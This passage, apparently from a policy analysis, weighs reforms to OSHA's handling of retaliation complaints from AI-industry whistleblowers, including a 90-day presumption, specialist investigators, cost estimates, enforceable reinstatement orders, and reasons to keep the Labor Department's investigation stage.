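If all 121 had passed that step, and employers had then failed to prove their defense as often as they did in the other cases, about 42 workers would have won instead of 13. This would have raised OSHA's merit rate from 3.6% of rulings to about 12%. The real gain would be smaller, because some of these workers lost their jobs long after reporting and many had weaker claims. Still, this proposal addresses the reasons OSHA gave for rejecting claims more directly than any other here.

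A company could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91 to retaliate. It also wouldn't settle whether the report was protected, the question on which an unclear law does the most harm. The presumption might have helped Wirth, because Salesforce would have had to show that it did not understand his messages as a warning about fraud.

A dedicated unit of specialist investigators would make fewer technical mistakes and could learn how AI companies test and release models. But nobody seems to have tested whether specialists improve outcomes for whistleblowers, and there may be too few complaints to keep a unit busy. At OSHA's 2025 rate of 23 completed cases per staff member, 50 average cases would occupy about two people for a year. If AI complaints were as rare as antitrust ones, even one full-time investigator would have little to do.

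It would make more sense to have one or two national experts who advise on AI complaints and also handle other technical cases. The proposed Office of Civil Rights could employ them, but Conn Maciel Carey notes that the department had published no guidance on how the office would work.

**Funding tied to the statute.** AI cases would probably take more work than average. Officials once said that Sarbanes-Oxley cases took two to six times as much work as section 11(c) cases. If AI cases took two to six times as much work as the average case, 50 complaints would need 4 to 13 staff. At the program's current cost of about $197,000 per employee, they would cost $0.9 million to $2.6 million a year.

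That would cost Congress little, but it would noticeably burden an office with 38 whistleblower staff. The money would probably lead to more completed cases, though not necessarily more wins. Congress would also have to specify what the money was for and require the department to report how it spent the money.

The Exxon case suggests a change that is missing from the amendments Gitau and colleagues propose. Congress could state that federal courts must enforce preliminary reinstatement orders, and that an order stays in force when the worker moves the case to court. Otherwise, an AI company could do what Exxon did, and a worker tired of waiting would have to give up the order to get a trial.

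### The case for keeping the agency stage

Dropping the Labor Department from the bill and sending every AI worker to court would be a mistake for workers who can't afford a lawyer, even though the department's investigations are slow and produce few merit findings. A hospital clerk who reports misuse of an AI system and loses a $45,000 job may struggle to find a lawyer willing to spend three years on the case, even if the law makes a losing employer pay the legal fees.

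OSHA's investigation is free, and the company's written response is useful even to a worker who plans to sue. The worker learns what the company will argue before spending much on lawyers. If the company later changes its explanation, the worker can use the first version as evidence of pretext.

The agency stage also produces most of the known benefits. At past rates, about 10 of the 50 AI workers would settle during the investigation, including some who would never have filed a lawsuit. OSHA can order reinstatement before any trial, which rarely happens in an ordinary lawsuit. Exxon's refusal to comply with such an order is a reason to make the orders enforceable rather than abolish them.

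Some employers might also prefer to keep OSHA investigations, which are private at first and cost much less than a lawsuit. A company that did nothing wrong can often end the matter at that stage.

The main argument against keeping the OSHA process is that a weak process could mislead workers into thinking they are safe. An engineer who expects OSHA to step in quickly may take a risk they would have avoided with better information. The Labor Department could reduce this problem by publishing how AI complaints end and how long they take.

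Making the agency stage optional would keep most of its advantages. But if well-paid workers all skipped it, the department would mainly handle complaints from people with little money or influence, and Congress might feel less pressure to fund it properly.
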